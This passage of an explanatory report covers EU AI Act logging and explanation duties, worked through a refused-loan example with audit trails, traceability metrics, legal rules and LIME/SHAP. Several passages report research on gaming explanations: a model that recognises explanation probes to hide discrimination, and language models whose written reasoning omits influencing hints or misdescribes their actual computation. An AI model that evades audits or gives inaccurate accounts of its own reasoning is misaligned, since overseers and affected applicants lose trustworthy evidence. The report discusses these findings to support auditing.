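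The draft defines an event broadly, including changes in input data, accuracy or security status, as well as expected changes that do not happen. For example, if a loan officer was supposed to review a borderline score and didn't, the system could log the missing review as an event. The provider must also keep reassessing which events to record.

The European draft refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of the technical detail. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard provides the technical foundation and the European one ties it to the Act. Neither was finished in June 2026, though the international standard had reached its final draft. The European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 is due in June 2027.

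The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, which CEN circulated for comment, describes a typical log entry as a time, a source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and an indication of how serious the event is. Three kinds of trigger can create an entry:

- **operation**, such as a software error, an unusual input or a user's request;
- **automated monitoring**, such as a check that detects bias or a gradual loss of accuracy;
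- **human oversight**, such as an operator's intervention.

When an error occurs, the log must also show what the system did next, including retries, fallbacks and messages to the user, according to *EU AI Act*, a summary by the German engineering association VDE.

The company chooses which events to log based on risk, and must justify its criteria in the technical documentation. It must also justify the precision of its timestamps. An auditor can check whether the logs follow the criteria, but the company wrote those criteria. Giving the company some freedom is hard to avoid because, according to the draft's introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

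### The chain behind a refusal

To reconstruct the refused loan, an investigator needs six facts:

| Link | Record for the refused applicant | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Income, debts and payment history as the model received them | Whether someone typed in the wrong income |
| Model version | The exact version that ran | Whether an update changed the result |
| Training data version | The set of loan histories behind that version | Whether the data left out people like the applicant |
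| Configuration | The threshold and other settings that day | Whether the bank had just raised the threshold |
| Output | The score | Whether the refusal followed from the score |
| Human action | Who reviewed the score and what they did | Whether an officer could have overridden it, or did |

The software company probably holds the record of the training data, and the bank probably holds the records of the threshold and the officer's action. Either could hold the records of the other links. All six records must therefore share identifiers, such as an application number and a model version, or the investigator will have no way to match them.

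Most existing tools for assessing these records are checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) has four checks on record-keeping, which cover operational logs, version control, the history of models and datasets, and rules for keeping and deleting records. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) has more detailed questions for hiring systems, such as how much detail the system logs about events, whether people can search the logs, and whether tampering triggers an alarm. These are sensible first questions for an auditor, but a company could answer yes to nearly all of them even if its logging system missed one decision in five.

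### Tamper-evident audit trails

Records are weak evidence if the company can quietly change them after a complaint. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a single chronological record in which later changes are detectable. In one of their hypothetical examples, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. When the customer complains months later, the bank has to search configuration files, experiment records and email threads to work out what had been running.

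In their design, software adds an entry to the trail whenever something relevant happens, such as the end of a training run, a release, a change of settings or a request to the model. People add entries for approvals, exceptions to the usual rules and formal statements, for example that the company has a licence for its data. The trail for the credit system might show that version 3 finished training in January, the risk committee approved it on 2 March, it went live on 4 March and a manager raised the threshold on 9 March. If the bank refused the applicant on 14 March, an investigator can see which version and threshold applied and who had authorised them.

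A **hash chain** protects the entries. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data, and even a tiny change in the data produces a different one. The fingerprint of each entry depends on the entry's content and on the previous fingerprint:

$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1}),$$

where $e_i$ is entry number $i$ and $H$ is the hash function. Suppose someone changes the threshold in entry 500 from 640 to 620. The fingerprint stored with entry 500 no longer fits its content. If the forger replaces it, it no longer fits the copy in entry 501, and so on to the end of the trail. An auditor can find the break by recalculating the whole chain.

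This protection does not stop someone who controls the entire file from changing an entry and quickly recalculating every later fingerprint. Ojewale and colleagues write that recalculating the fingerprints also shows whether anyone has cut the trail short, but a simple chain is still valid when its last hundred entries are missing. One of their optional extras addresses both problems. The company regularly deposits the latest fingerprint with an outside timestamping service, and an auditor compares the trail with it. Fingerprints cannot reveal events that the system never recorded.

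The paper also presents a small open-source version as a proof of concept. It leaves to future research whether auditors would use such trails and whether companies would behave differently because of them. It also warns that a trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. The credit system's trail can show that the threshold went up five days before the refusal, but somebody still has to work out whether the applicant would have passed under the old threshold.

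### The history of the data and the model

An audit trail can identify the training data, but someone also has to record where the data came from and what people did to it. In *AI Model Passport*, Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that collects much of this information automatically and gives each model an identity that others can verify. They used it on a model that outlines suspected tumours in prostate scans, within an EU-funded project that holds data from more than 14,300 patients.

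The tool divides the work into stages, such as converting the scans, preparing them, training the model and testing it. For each stage it stores the settings, the software versions and a fingerprint of every script, input and output. The framework also covers the people who marked up the scans and their years of experience, since a less experienced radiologist may outline a tumour less accurately. Developers must enter what software can't detect, including the model's purpose and possible misuses.

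A similar passport for the credit model would let an investigator trace "version 3" to the particular loan histories it was built from, and see who had decided what counted as a default. It would not help with the individual refusal, because the tool doesn't yet monitor models in use. The passport also documents only the model that the developers finally selected, so it would not show whether the software company had tested and rejected a fairer version.

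The fingerprints in the prostate example use MD5, an old method that is good at catching accidental changes. But researchers showed long ago how to create two different files with the same MD5 fingerprint, so it offers little protection against a dishonest developer. Kalokyri and colleagues also compare their tool with seven others, including model cards, and give only their own full marks in every column. Those marks are generous, because the tool gets credit for covering a model's full lifecycle despite the missing monitoring, and for being open source although only project members could get the code.

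### Average coverage and complete chains

With records like these, an assessor can put a number on traceability, and the choice of number matters a great deal. The training data needs only one record per model version, because everyone scored by version 3 shares it. The bank and the software company must capture the other five links afresh for each decision. Suppose they record each of the five for 95 per cent of decisions. The average coverage is

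$$A = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i = 0.95,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of decisions for which link $i$ is on record. If the gaps are independent, meaning that a missing input makes a missing score no more or less likely, the share of decisions with all five links is

$$C = \prod_{i=1}^{5} p_i = 0.95^5 \approx 0.77.$$

Out of 10,000 decisions, about 2,260 would lack at least one link. The result depends on where the gaps fall:

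| Gaps | Average coverage | Decisions with a complete chain |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same decisions | 95% | 95% |
| Independent | 95% | 77% |
| Never two in the same decision | 95% | 75% |

An auditor who wants to know whether the bank can account for its refusals needs the share of complete chains. The applicant's complaint concerns one decision, and having four of the five links may not be enough to settle it. If the input is missing, the bank can prove which model, threshold and score it used but still not know whether the income was right. The average is more useful to the engineers, especially when split by link, because they can see what to repair. If gaps are independent, they would have to record each link about 99 per cent of the time to get complete chains for 95 per cent of decisions.

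Gaps are unlikely to be independent. A server failure may erase several links at once, which raises the share of complete chains for a given average rate of missing links. But failures also tend to cluster around updates, when mistakes in the model are more likely. If the software company loses the training record for version 3, the loss breaks the full six-link chain for every applicant that version scored.

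Measuring the share of complete chains is therefore safer than calculating it. An auditor could draw 100 refusal letters at random and try to reconstruct each decision. If 77 of the 100 chains are complete, the true share is probably between about 69 and 85 per cent. The auditor can also run each recorded input through the recorded version of the model and check whether it produces the same score. If it doesn't, at least one of the records is wrong, even though a simple count would treat the chain as complete.

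Article 12 sets no minimum for any of these figures. A bank that reports "95 per cent traceability" may be using either measure, so the figure is hard to interpret unless the bank also states how it was calculated.

### Outputs that vary

The replay test works for a typical credit model, which gives the same score whenever it gets the same inputs. It often fails for a language model like the one that reads applicants' bank statements, because such models usually generate text with some randomness. The model could extract an income of EUR 2,400 from a statement on Monday and EUR 2,040 from the same statement on Tuesday.

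A log for such a model needs the instructions it received and the settings that control how much its answers vary. Ojewale and colleagues include both. Running the model again with the same instructions and settings may still give a different answer, so the company has to save the original output. The software by Ojewale and colleagues stores fingerprints of each request and response, with an optional short preview of the text. A fingerprint can confirm that a customer's copy of an answer is genuine if the copy matches to the last character, but the company can't use it to recover an answer that wasn't saved.

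Repeated runs still have some value. If the software company runs the same bank statement through the model 100 times and the model misreads the income 12 times, an error in the applicant's case is plausible, but only the saved output can show whether it happened.

### Agents and outside suppliers

Reconstructing a decision is harder when a system calls on other systems. An AI agent might fetch the applicant's statements from one service, check for fraud with another and use a third to estimate income. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that no single log captures the complete decision in such cases, because the evidence is spread across several agents. It proposes a protocol for tracing decisions between agents but leaves the formal specification to future work. Even if each of ten calls is recorded 99 per cent of the time, only about 90 per cent of decisions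 would have a complete chain of records, assuming the gaps are independent.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* interprets the law as treating several services and a model working together as one AI system with one provider and one deployer. But when an authority asks the provider for logs, the provider has to hand them over only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The software company may well not control the fraud-checking firm's logs, so it would need a contractual right to them.

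A supplier can also update a language model without changing its name, so the software company's log may show the same model from one day to the next although its behaviour has changed. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* therefore includes a question on whether the logs record each call to an outside component, what the component returned, and its identifier or version. The company can log the version only if the supplier discloses it. Otherwise, the company could run a fixed set of test statements through the model every day, which would reveal some changes but not their causes.

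For records that a supplier won't share, Ojewale and colleagues suggest **signed pointers**. The supplier publishes and digitally signs a reference to an entry in its own log, together with a few harmless details such as the model version and a fingerprint of the file. An auditor can then check that the software company's records and the supplier's refer to the same model, without seeing the supplier's secrets. But a pointer can't replace the model itself, and once a supplier has retired a version, nobody else may be able to rerun it, as METR found when OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

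### Privacy limits on logs

The most useful log of a loan decision also contains detailed information about the applicant's finances. Data protection law requires companies to keep no more of this information than they need, so Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording facts about a request rather than its full text. That advice suits a chatbot that answers general questions about mortgages, but for a loan decision it could remove the income and debts that an investigator most needs to see.

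Logs can also expose employees. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed an open-source tool, Langfuse, to record its language models' inputs and outputs. Its engineers soon found the tool useful for handling customers' complaints, since they no longer had to rely on incomplete descriptions of what had gone wrong. But the tool did not identify the people who checked the results. Recording their identities would have required changes to the login and logging systems and might have conflicted with privacy. The Act requires those identities only for remote biometric identification, but the bank needs them to complete the last link in its chain. A record of how often each loan officer overrides the model could also be used to monitor staff.

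Other laws limit what a company may do with a log it already has. Swiss rules quoted by EDÖB, the country's data protection authority, require certain logs of who processed personal data to be kept for at least a year in a separate system. Only people who check data protection or the security and traceability of the data may use them, and only for that purpose. A Swiss bank would therefore probably need another log for its credit decisions. Under ICO's *How long can we keep logs for?*, British guidance for law-enforcement bodies, there is no fixed retention period, but these bodies should allow for longer investigations and court cases.

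One way to reconcile these demands is to store personal data outside the trail. In Ojewale and colleagues' design, the trail can hold fingerprints and redacted summaries that point to fuller logs with stricter access. The bank could then delete an applicant's details when required without breaking the chain or losing proof that a record had existed, although the input itself would be gone.

Coverage therefore falls as decisions get older, and an auditor needs the figure for each age of decision.

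## What explanations does the law require, and do explainability scores measure them?

Several laws require someone to give reasons for a refusal, and even a complete log doesn't supply them. The laws differ on who gets the explanation and what that person should be able to do with it, so an explanation that satisfies one law may not satisfy another.

### What the bank has to understand

In the European Commission's amended text, Article 13(1) of the AI Act requires the way a high-risk system works to be clear enough for the deployer, here the bank, to understand what an output means and use it suitably. For example, a loan officer can interpret an applicant's score of 620 from the credit system if the software company has explained that about 8 per cent of people with this score fail to repay, and that the estimate is less reliable for people with short credit histories. The officer then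 knows when to ask for more evidence.

This doesn't necessarily require reasons for each score. The Act requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency" and ties it to the duties of providers and deployers in the same chapter. The bank's duty to explain its decisions to applicants is in a different chapter. The software company could therefore argue that Article 13(1) doesn't oblige it to build a system whose individual scores the bank can explain. A bank that expects complaints would benefit from covering this in its contract.

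### What the applicant can ask the bank

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The system must have a use listed in Annex III, other than critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly serious effect on the person, who must consider that effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A refused loan probably qualifies, at least if the applicant suspects discrimination.

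The bank might reply that its system scores every applicant, that this one got 620 and that it refuses anyone below 640. That describes the system's role, and the bank could claim it also covers the main elements of the decision. But the applicant would still not know what to dispute. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) reads the Article more broadly and presumes that explaining the system's role includes explaining why it produced an unfavourable output for this person. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. The broader reading fits the word "meaningful" better, but the Article does not list what an explanation must contain.

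The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the sections that the 2026 amendment postponed. Article 86 is not among them, so the right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Like registration, however, it depends on a classification rule that starts in December 2027, so applicants probably can't use it yet.

In the wording published on EUR-Lex, the exemption for systems already on the market covers "operators", and the Act counts deployers as operators. A bank that keeps using a credit system that was on the market before December 2027 may therefore not have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86 until the system's design changes significantly.

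Article 86 also applies only to the extent that no other EU law already gives the same right. Data protection law largely gives that right for fully automated refusals, so Article 86 will probably matter most where a person makes the final decision with the help of a score, as when a recruiter reads both an applicant's CV and the system's rating.

### The credit score that contradicted its explanation

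The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. When a company makes a significant decision about someone by purely automated means, Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The bank's refusal is such a decision if its software rejects everyone below 640.

A lender can't avoid the rule just by buying scores from another firm. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

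In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how much a company must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing EUR 10 a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, the firm that assessed her, told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received showed that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

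The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how.

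The Court also suggested that, for a credit profile, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. An example of such a **counterfactual explanation** is "If your debts had been lower by this amount, we would have approved the loan". The Court left it to the Austrian court to decide whether this would be enough in the case before it.

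Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company must show the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a general ban on access to trade secrets.

The ruling gives less guidance on how to check an explanation. An expert in the Austrian proceedings wanted the company to give the woman who had been scored its formula, the value it assigned her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. With these, she could have tested whether the explanation was true. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's proposal. People have a right to a truthful explanation but will often need an authority or a judge to check whether the one they received is true.

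### American refusal notices

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender normally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

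But the notice can be very brief. According to the official commentary on the regulation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The commentary also lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying how this counted against the applicant. The reasons must be factors the scoring system actually used. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau added that a lender can't justify a vague notice by saying its model is too complex to understand.

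Such a notice can help an applicant spot a mistake or suspect discrimination, but it doesn't have to say how to qualify next time. India's central bank similarly requires lenders to give the main reason or reasons for a rejection in writing, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

| Rule | Who explains to whom | What the recipient should be able to do | Is "you scored 620 and we require 640" enough? |
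|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13(1) | Software company to bank | Interpret and use the score properly | No, the bank must know what a score means |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Bank to applicant | Understand the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Bank to applicant | Understand and contest an automated decision | No |
| US refusal notice | Lender to applicant | Know the principal reasons | No |

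### How LIME and SHAP work

None of these rules prescribes a technique for finding the reasons. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) counted more than 100 techniques in 30 surveys for *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. The best known are LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output. Both work on almost any model because they need only its inputs and outputs.

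**LIME** replaces the model with a simpler one that is roughly right for similar applicants:

1. It creates a few thousand invented applicants by randomly changing the real applicant's details.
2. It asks the credit model to score each of them.
3. It gives more weight to the invented applicants who most resemble the real one.
4. It fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, to these scores.
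5. It presents the weights in that formula as the importance of each input.

**SHAP** uses a method that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a joint profit fairly among partners. Here the "profit" is the gap between the applicant's score and the average score:

1. It starts from the average score for all applicants.
2. It fills in the real applicant's details one at a time and notes how much the expected score changes.
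3. It repeats this for every possible order of the details, because the effect of one may depend on which others are already there.
4. It averages the changes for each detail.

As Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) put it in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, the results always add up to the score:

$$f(x_0) = E(f(X)) + \Phi_1(x_0) + \dots + \Phi_d(x_0),$$

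where $f(x_0)$ is the applicant's score, $E(f(X))$ is the average score and $\Phi_j(x_0)$ is the contribution of input $j$. With three inputs there are six possible orders. With 20 there are more than two billion billion, so the software often has to estimate the values from a sample, which can make them less accurate.

### One refusal, two rankings

The two methods can disagree even about a model simple enough to write on one line. Suppose the credit score is

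$$761 - 3D + 3I - 75M,$$

where $D$ is the percentage of monthly income that goes on debt repayments, $I$ is monthly income in hundreds of euros, and $M$ is 1 if the applicant has ever missed a payment and 0 otherwise. The applicant spends 40 per cent of an income of EUR 1,800 on debts and has missed three payments. The score is $761 - 120 + 54 - 75 = 620$.

The average applicant spends 35 per cent of income on debts and earns EUR 2,800, and one in five has missed a payment, so the average score is 725. SHAP divides the 105-point gap between that average and this applicant's score of 620 among the factors. LIME uses only small changes around the applicant, here people with two to four missed payments. The table shows each LIME weight multiplied by a typical difference between applicants, 15 percentage points in the share of income spent on debts or EUR 1,000 in income, so that the weights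 can be compared.

| Factor | SHAP: points lost against the average | Rank | LIME: effect of a typical difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 60 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Income | 30 | 2 | 30 | 2 |
| Debts | 15 | 3 | 45 | 1 |

For an applicant refused after three missed payments, SHAP attributes the refusal mainly to those payments, while LIME gives them no weight. Both results are correct, because SHAP explains why the applicant scored below average and LIME describes how small changes would affect the score. Going from three missed payments to two makes no difference, because the model applies the same penalty to anyone who has missed at least one.

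The American commentary allows an approach much like SHAP's. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants. The lender may instead compare the applicant with people who only just passed, which can produce a different list. The applicant can't tell from the notice which comparison the lender used.

### Fidelity, stability and agreement

Researchers usually judge explanations by measurable properties. **Fidelity**, also called faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Sovrano and colleagues divide it into three parts: the explanation names only factors that influenced the output, leaves out none that did, and covers the model's full rationale. For a simplified model $g$ like LIME's, a common measure is

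$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i \,(f(z_i) - g(z_i))^2}{\sum_i w_i \,(f(z_i) - \bar f)^2},$$

where $z_i$ is an invented applicant, $w_i$ is that applicant's weight and $\bar f$ is the weighted average score. A perfect match gives 1.

In the loan example, LIME's formula can score a perfect 1 because the model behaves exactly like a weighted sum in the narrow range that LIME examined. But the formula omits a 75-point penalty without which the applicant would have passed easily. SHAP's contributions also add up exactly to the model's score. Both explanations do perfectly on their own measures but give opposite rankings.

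**Stability** means that similar people get similar explanations. Günther and colleagues call SHAP values stable in a region around the applicant if none changes by more than a set tolerance there. In the example, SHAP attributes the same 60 points to missed payments for someone who has missed one payment instead of three. LIME's explanation would change sharply, because its generated neighbours would now include people with a clean record. LIME can also give the same applicant different explanations on different runs, because it generates the neighbours at random.

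**Agreement** is usually the share of the top few factors that two methods have in common. Here the methods rank different factors first, so agreement is zero for the top factor. It is 50 per cent for the top two, because only income appears in both lists. The full rankings are exact opposites, so the correlation between them is −1.

In a 2022 study by Krishna and colleagues, most of the 25 data scientists interviewed said they had encountered disagreement between explanation methods in their work, and they tended to settle it by personal preference or rule of thumb. Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue in *Bridging the Gap in XAI* that the problem arises because nobody has a set of correct explanations to compare the others with. Researchers have to measure desirable properties instead, and the choice of property can determine which method ranks highest.

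Whether two explanation methods agree is weak evidence of whether they are correct, since they may agree because they make the same mistake or disagree because they answer different questions. The comparison is most useful as a warning to find out which question the applicant is asking.

### Advice that may stop working

The refused applicant needs 20 more points, and neither ranking shows how to get them. A record with no missed payments would be enough, but the applicant can't undo the payments already missed. Cutting debts from 40 to 33 per cent of income would raise the score to 641. SHAP ranked debts as the least important factor, but they may be the one the applicant can do most about.

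A counterfactual explanation gives this information directly, but it can also mislead. If the bank calculates it by changing only the income figure, it will tell the applicant to earn EUR 700 more a month. But a pay rise also reduces the share of income that goes on debts, so about EUR 225 more would be enough if the repayments stay the same. An applicant who believed the EUR 700 figure might not reapply for years.

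Günther and colleagues describe a similar problem. A 32-year-old earning USD 50,000 is told she would get a loan if she had USD 14,000 in her account instead of USD 4,000. She plans to save the difference over two years, assuming that saving even more would do no harm and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. With a complex model, either assumption could be false, and she has no way of knowing. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual explanation like this one gives essentially no information about how the model behaves unless it holds for some range of values around the applicant or around the suggested change.

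SHAP has a similar problem. In one example, a model's predicted risk of heart disease falls with age for a particular patient, but the chart of SHAP values for age slopes upwards, so a doctor would naturally conclude that the risk rises with age. The chart shows only the contribution of age, but the contributions of other factors, such as chest pain during exercise, may also change with age.

One proposal is that whoever supplies an explanation should add an **explanation card**, which states in plain language how far the explanation holds. A sample card, based on a model trained on old German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutschmarks, and says that this will work as long as the applicant doesn't also open a checking account. The applicant needs to know this, even though it sounds absurd, and it might also make the bank question whether it should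 be using the model.

A card can also show that an explanation is useless, as it would for the heart patient's chart. A card is therefore more informative than a high fidelity score, but it still depends on the bank to examine its own model properly and report the results.

### Explanations that hide discrimination

A company can also produce a misleading explanation on purpose. In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed how to fool LIME and SHAP. These methods test a model on invented people, who often have combinations of details that real applicants don't have. Slack and colleagues trained a program to recognise the invented people. Their system discriminated against real applicants but treated the invented ones fairly, so the explanations often pointed to harmless factors. The trick worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

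Companies can influence the scores for explanations as well. According to Seth and Sankarapu, many measures depend on settings, such as the baseline for comparison, that someone can adjust until a preferred method scores well. They also warn that developers can optimise an explanation for a particular measure without making it truer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that an explanation offered as proof of fairness may be "evidence only that the explanation was generated".

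The Austrian case suggests that there are worries besides deliberate trickery. Dun & Bradstreet's explanation contradicted its own assessment, and a fidelity score would not have helped the woman, because the company would have calculated it itself.

Counterfactuals are easier for an outsider to test. If the bank says that the application would have passed with debts at 33 per cent of income, a supervisor can submit that application to the same version of the system and check. A claim that missed payments contributed 60 points is harder to check because the figure depends on which average the bank used.

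### Whether the reader is better off

A faithful explanation may still be of little use to the person who receives it. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal experts judged whether explanations of an automated decision would meet the GDPR's requirements. They found a SHAP summary of the whole model insufficient because it didn't deal with the individual's case. They found the SHAP chart for the individual too complex and still incomplete. None of the explanations gave enough information about what the person could do next. A combination of methods was better than any single one.

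These were lawyers assessing an invented case, and ordinary applicants might find such charts even harder. People can also trust explanations too much. In experiments that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. If explanations have that effect on a loan officer who is supposed to notice bad scores, they do the opposite of what Article 13(1) is meant to achieve.

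One reply to these criticisms is that explanations can be useful without serving the public. An engineer who sees that the postcode dominates thousands of SHAP charts has found something to investigate, even if no applicant could read the charts. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes that British hospitals use SHAP summaries to identify hazards before they introduce an AI tool and to watch for changes afterwards. This is a sensible use of SHAP, but it doesn't give the patient or the applicant any reasons.

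### Counting the questions an explanation answers

A different kind of score rates the text of an explanation. Sovrano and Fabio Vitali developed the **degree of explainability** from the idea that explaining something means answering questions about it. A text scores higher when it answers more kinds of relevant question, such as why, how, what if and who.

Their software first identifies the topics that the text should explain, such as the applicant's score or the threshold. It then combines each topic with each kind of question. A language model rates how relevant each passage is to the resulting question on a scale from 0 to 1, and the software ignores ratings below a minimum. In simplified form, the average score is

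$$\text{DoX} = \frac{1}{|Q|\,|A|}\sum_{q \in Q}\sum_{a \in A} P(q, a),$$

where $Q$ is the set of question types, $A$ is the set of topics, and $P(q,a)$ adds up the ratings of the passages that answer question type $q$ about topic $a$.

The bank's reply about 620 and 640 would score low because it covers little beyond what happened. The score would rise, and the applicant would be better off, if the bank added the main reasons, the change that would have led to approval and the name of someone who could review the decision. In this respect the measure is closer to the legal tests than fidelity is, because it depends on what a reader can find out. Sovrano and Vitali tested it on systems for health care and finance, in studies with more than 190 participants.

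But the software checks whether a passage is relevant to a question, not whether it is true, so a fluent account of "equal weighting" could score well even if the company had done something else. Longer texts also tend to score higher because they can answer more questions. The Court of Justice expressly rejected a detailed description of every step as a way of informing the applicant, so a bank that tried to maximise its score could produce a document that breaches the GDPR. The score is probably most useful for finding questions that an explanation has missed.

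### Experts' marks for explanation methods

Sovrano and colleagues (2026) instead scored the methods themselves. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as fidelity, stability and brevity, then combined the ratings into a score for each group of provisions in the AI Act. SHAP scored highest for every group. For Article 86, it got 1.0 for fidelity, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity, an average of 0.8. LIME got the lowest possible rating for stability.

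ChatGPT estimated the initial ratings, and the three researchers changed all of them after reviewing the literature. They state that the scores do not prove legal compliance and are meaningful only for comparing these ten methods.

The result for Article 86 is open to doubt even as a comparison. SHAP got 4 out of 5 for stability, but Günther and colleagues show that its stability depends on the model. SHAP should get full marks for the simple formula above and perhaps very low ones for a model in which many factors interact. The ratings also don't cover whether a person could use the explanation to contest a decision, which is where the legal experts found SHAP lacking. DiCE, which produces counterfactuals, would get only about 0.67 under the same scoring formula, although counterfactuals are the form of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested.

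### Models simple enough to read

The bank can avoid many of these problems by using a model that people can understand directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for such models instead of after-the-fact explanations of opaque ones. If the credit score is the sum of three terms, the bank can show the applicant the points for each. Günther and colleagues confirm that SHAP also works as people expect for **additive models**, in which each factor contributes a separate amount. For these models, SHAP values show exactly how the score changes with each factor.

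For credit data, a simple model can be nearly as accurate as an opaque one. In a 2018 competition run by the scoring company FICO, Rudin's team entered a readable model that predicted loan defaults about as well as the opaque alternatives. Accuracy matters because a less accurate model refuses more people who would have repaid. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says the usual objection, that simple models are less accurate, "must be tested, not assumed". A bank that prefers a neural network should therefore compare it with a good scorecard first and keep the results.

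A readable model has drawbacks. Applicants may learn to game it, and competitors may copy it. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues with about 3,800 participants, people who saw the workings of a simple model could predict its outputs better but were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much to take in. A scorecard with 300 lines is also too long to be readable in practice.

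There is still a strong case for using a simple model when a loan decision is based on a table of facts, because the bank can give the true reasons for the decision without estimating them. But no simple formula can replace a language model that reads applicants' bank statements.

### When a language model explains itself

A language model can write an explanation of its own answer. If asked why it put the applicant's monthly income at EUR 1,800, it might say that it left out a EUR 400 transfer because this looked like a gift. Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Both kinds of text are much easier to read than a SHAP chart, but they may not describe what produced the answer.

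In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They added hints to questions, selected the cases in which the hint had changed the answer, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. In another study that year, Anthropic examined the internal computations of a smaller model as it added two numbers. The model estimated the sum and worked out the last digit separately. When asked how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

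Newer models have replaced all of these. When the evaluator METR repeated the hint experiment in 2025 with hints that were too difficult to use without working them out, the models' written reasoning nearly always revealed the hints. Written reasoning seems to be more reliable when a model needs it to solve the problem than when it could have answered straight away. A model can often read a bank statement without written reasoning, so its account of how it did so deserves less trust.

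The evidence from 2026 is also mixed. Unedited reasoning helped METR reconstruct the break-in, but newer models are reportedly harder to monitor. Customers often see less than investigators because several companies show them only a summary of the reasoning.

A safer method is to change the input and see whether the output changes, as with a credit score. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* adapts counterfactuals to generative systems. The software company could relabel the EUR 400 transfer as wages and rerun the statement several times, because the model's answers vary. If the income figure stays at EUR 1,800, the explanation about a gift was probably wrong.

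In the applicant's case, the bank may not need to explain how the model produced its output. It can tell the applicant that it counted an income of EUR 1,800, and the applicant can check this figure against the bank statement.

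## How is a score mapped to a requirement, and when does the mapping hold?

An explanation with a fidelity of 0.9, or a complete chain of records for 77 per cent of decisions, has no legal meaning by itself. Someone has to link the number to a provision and argue that a good result is evidence of compliance. The argument takes six steps, shown here for two duties in the loan example:

| Step | Article 19: keep logs for at least six months | Article 13(1): the bank can interpret the score |
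|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the provision into checkable claims | No log under the company's control disappears within six months | A loan officer knows what a score of 620 means and when to distrust it |
| 2. Name the evidence | The stored logs and the deletion settings | The instructions for use; officers' answers to test cases |
| 3. Choose an indicator | Share of decisions from just under six months ago that still have a log | Share of test cases that officers interpret correctly |
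| 4. Set a threshold | 100 per cent | 90 per cent, say |
| 5. Combine with other claims | Six months must also suit the system's purpose | The instructions must also contain every required item |
| 6. Decide | A missing log needs a legal excuse, such as a data protection rule | A low result calls for better instructions; a high one is still open to challenge |

The Act sets the threshold for the logs, so two assessors would probably reach the same answer. But Article 13 gives no reason to require officers to get 90 per cent of the cases right rather than 80. An assessor could also make the test easier by choosing simpler cases. Many of the Act's transparency duties leave both the threshold and the choice of cases to the assessor.

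### Ways to divide a requirement

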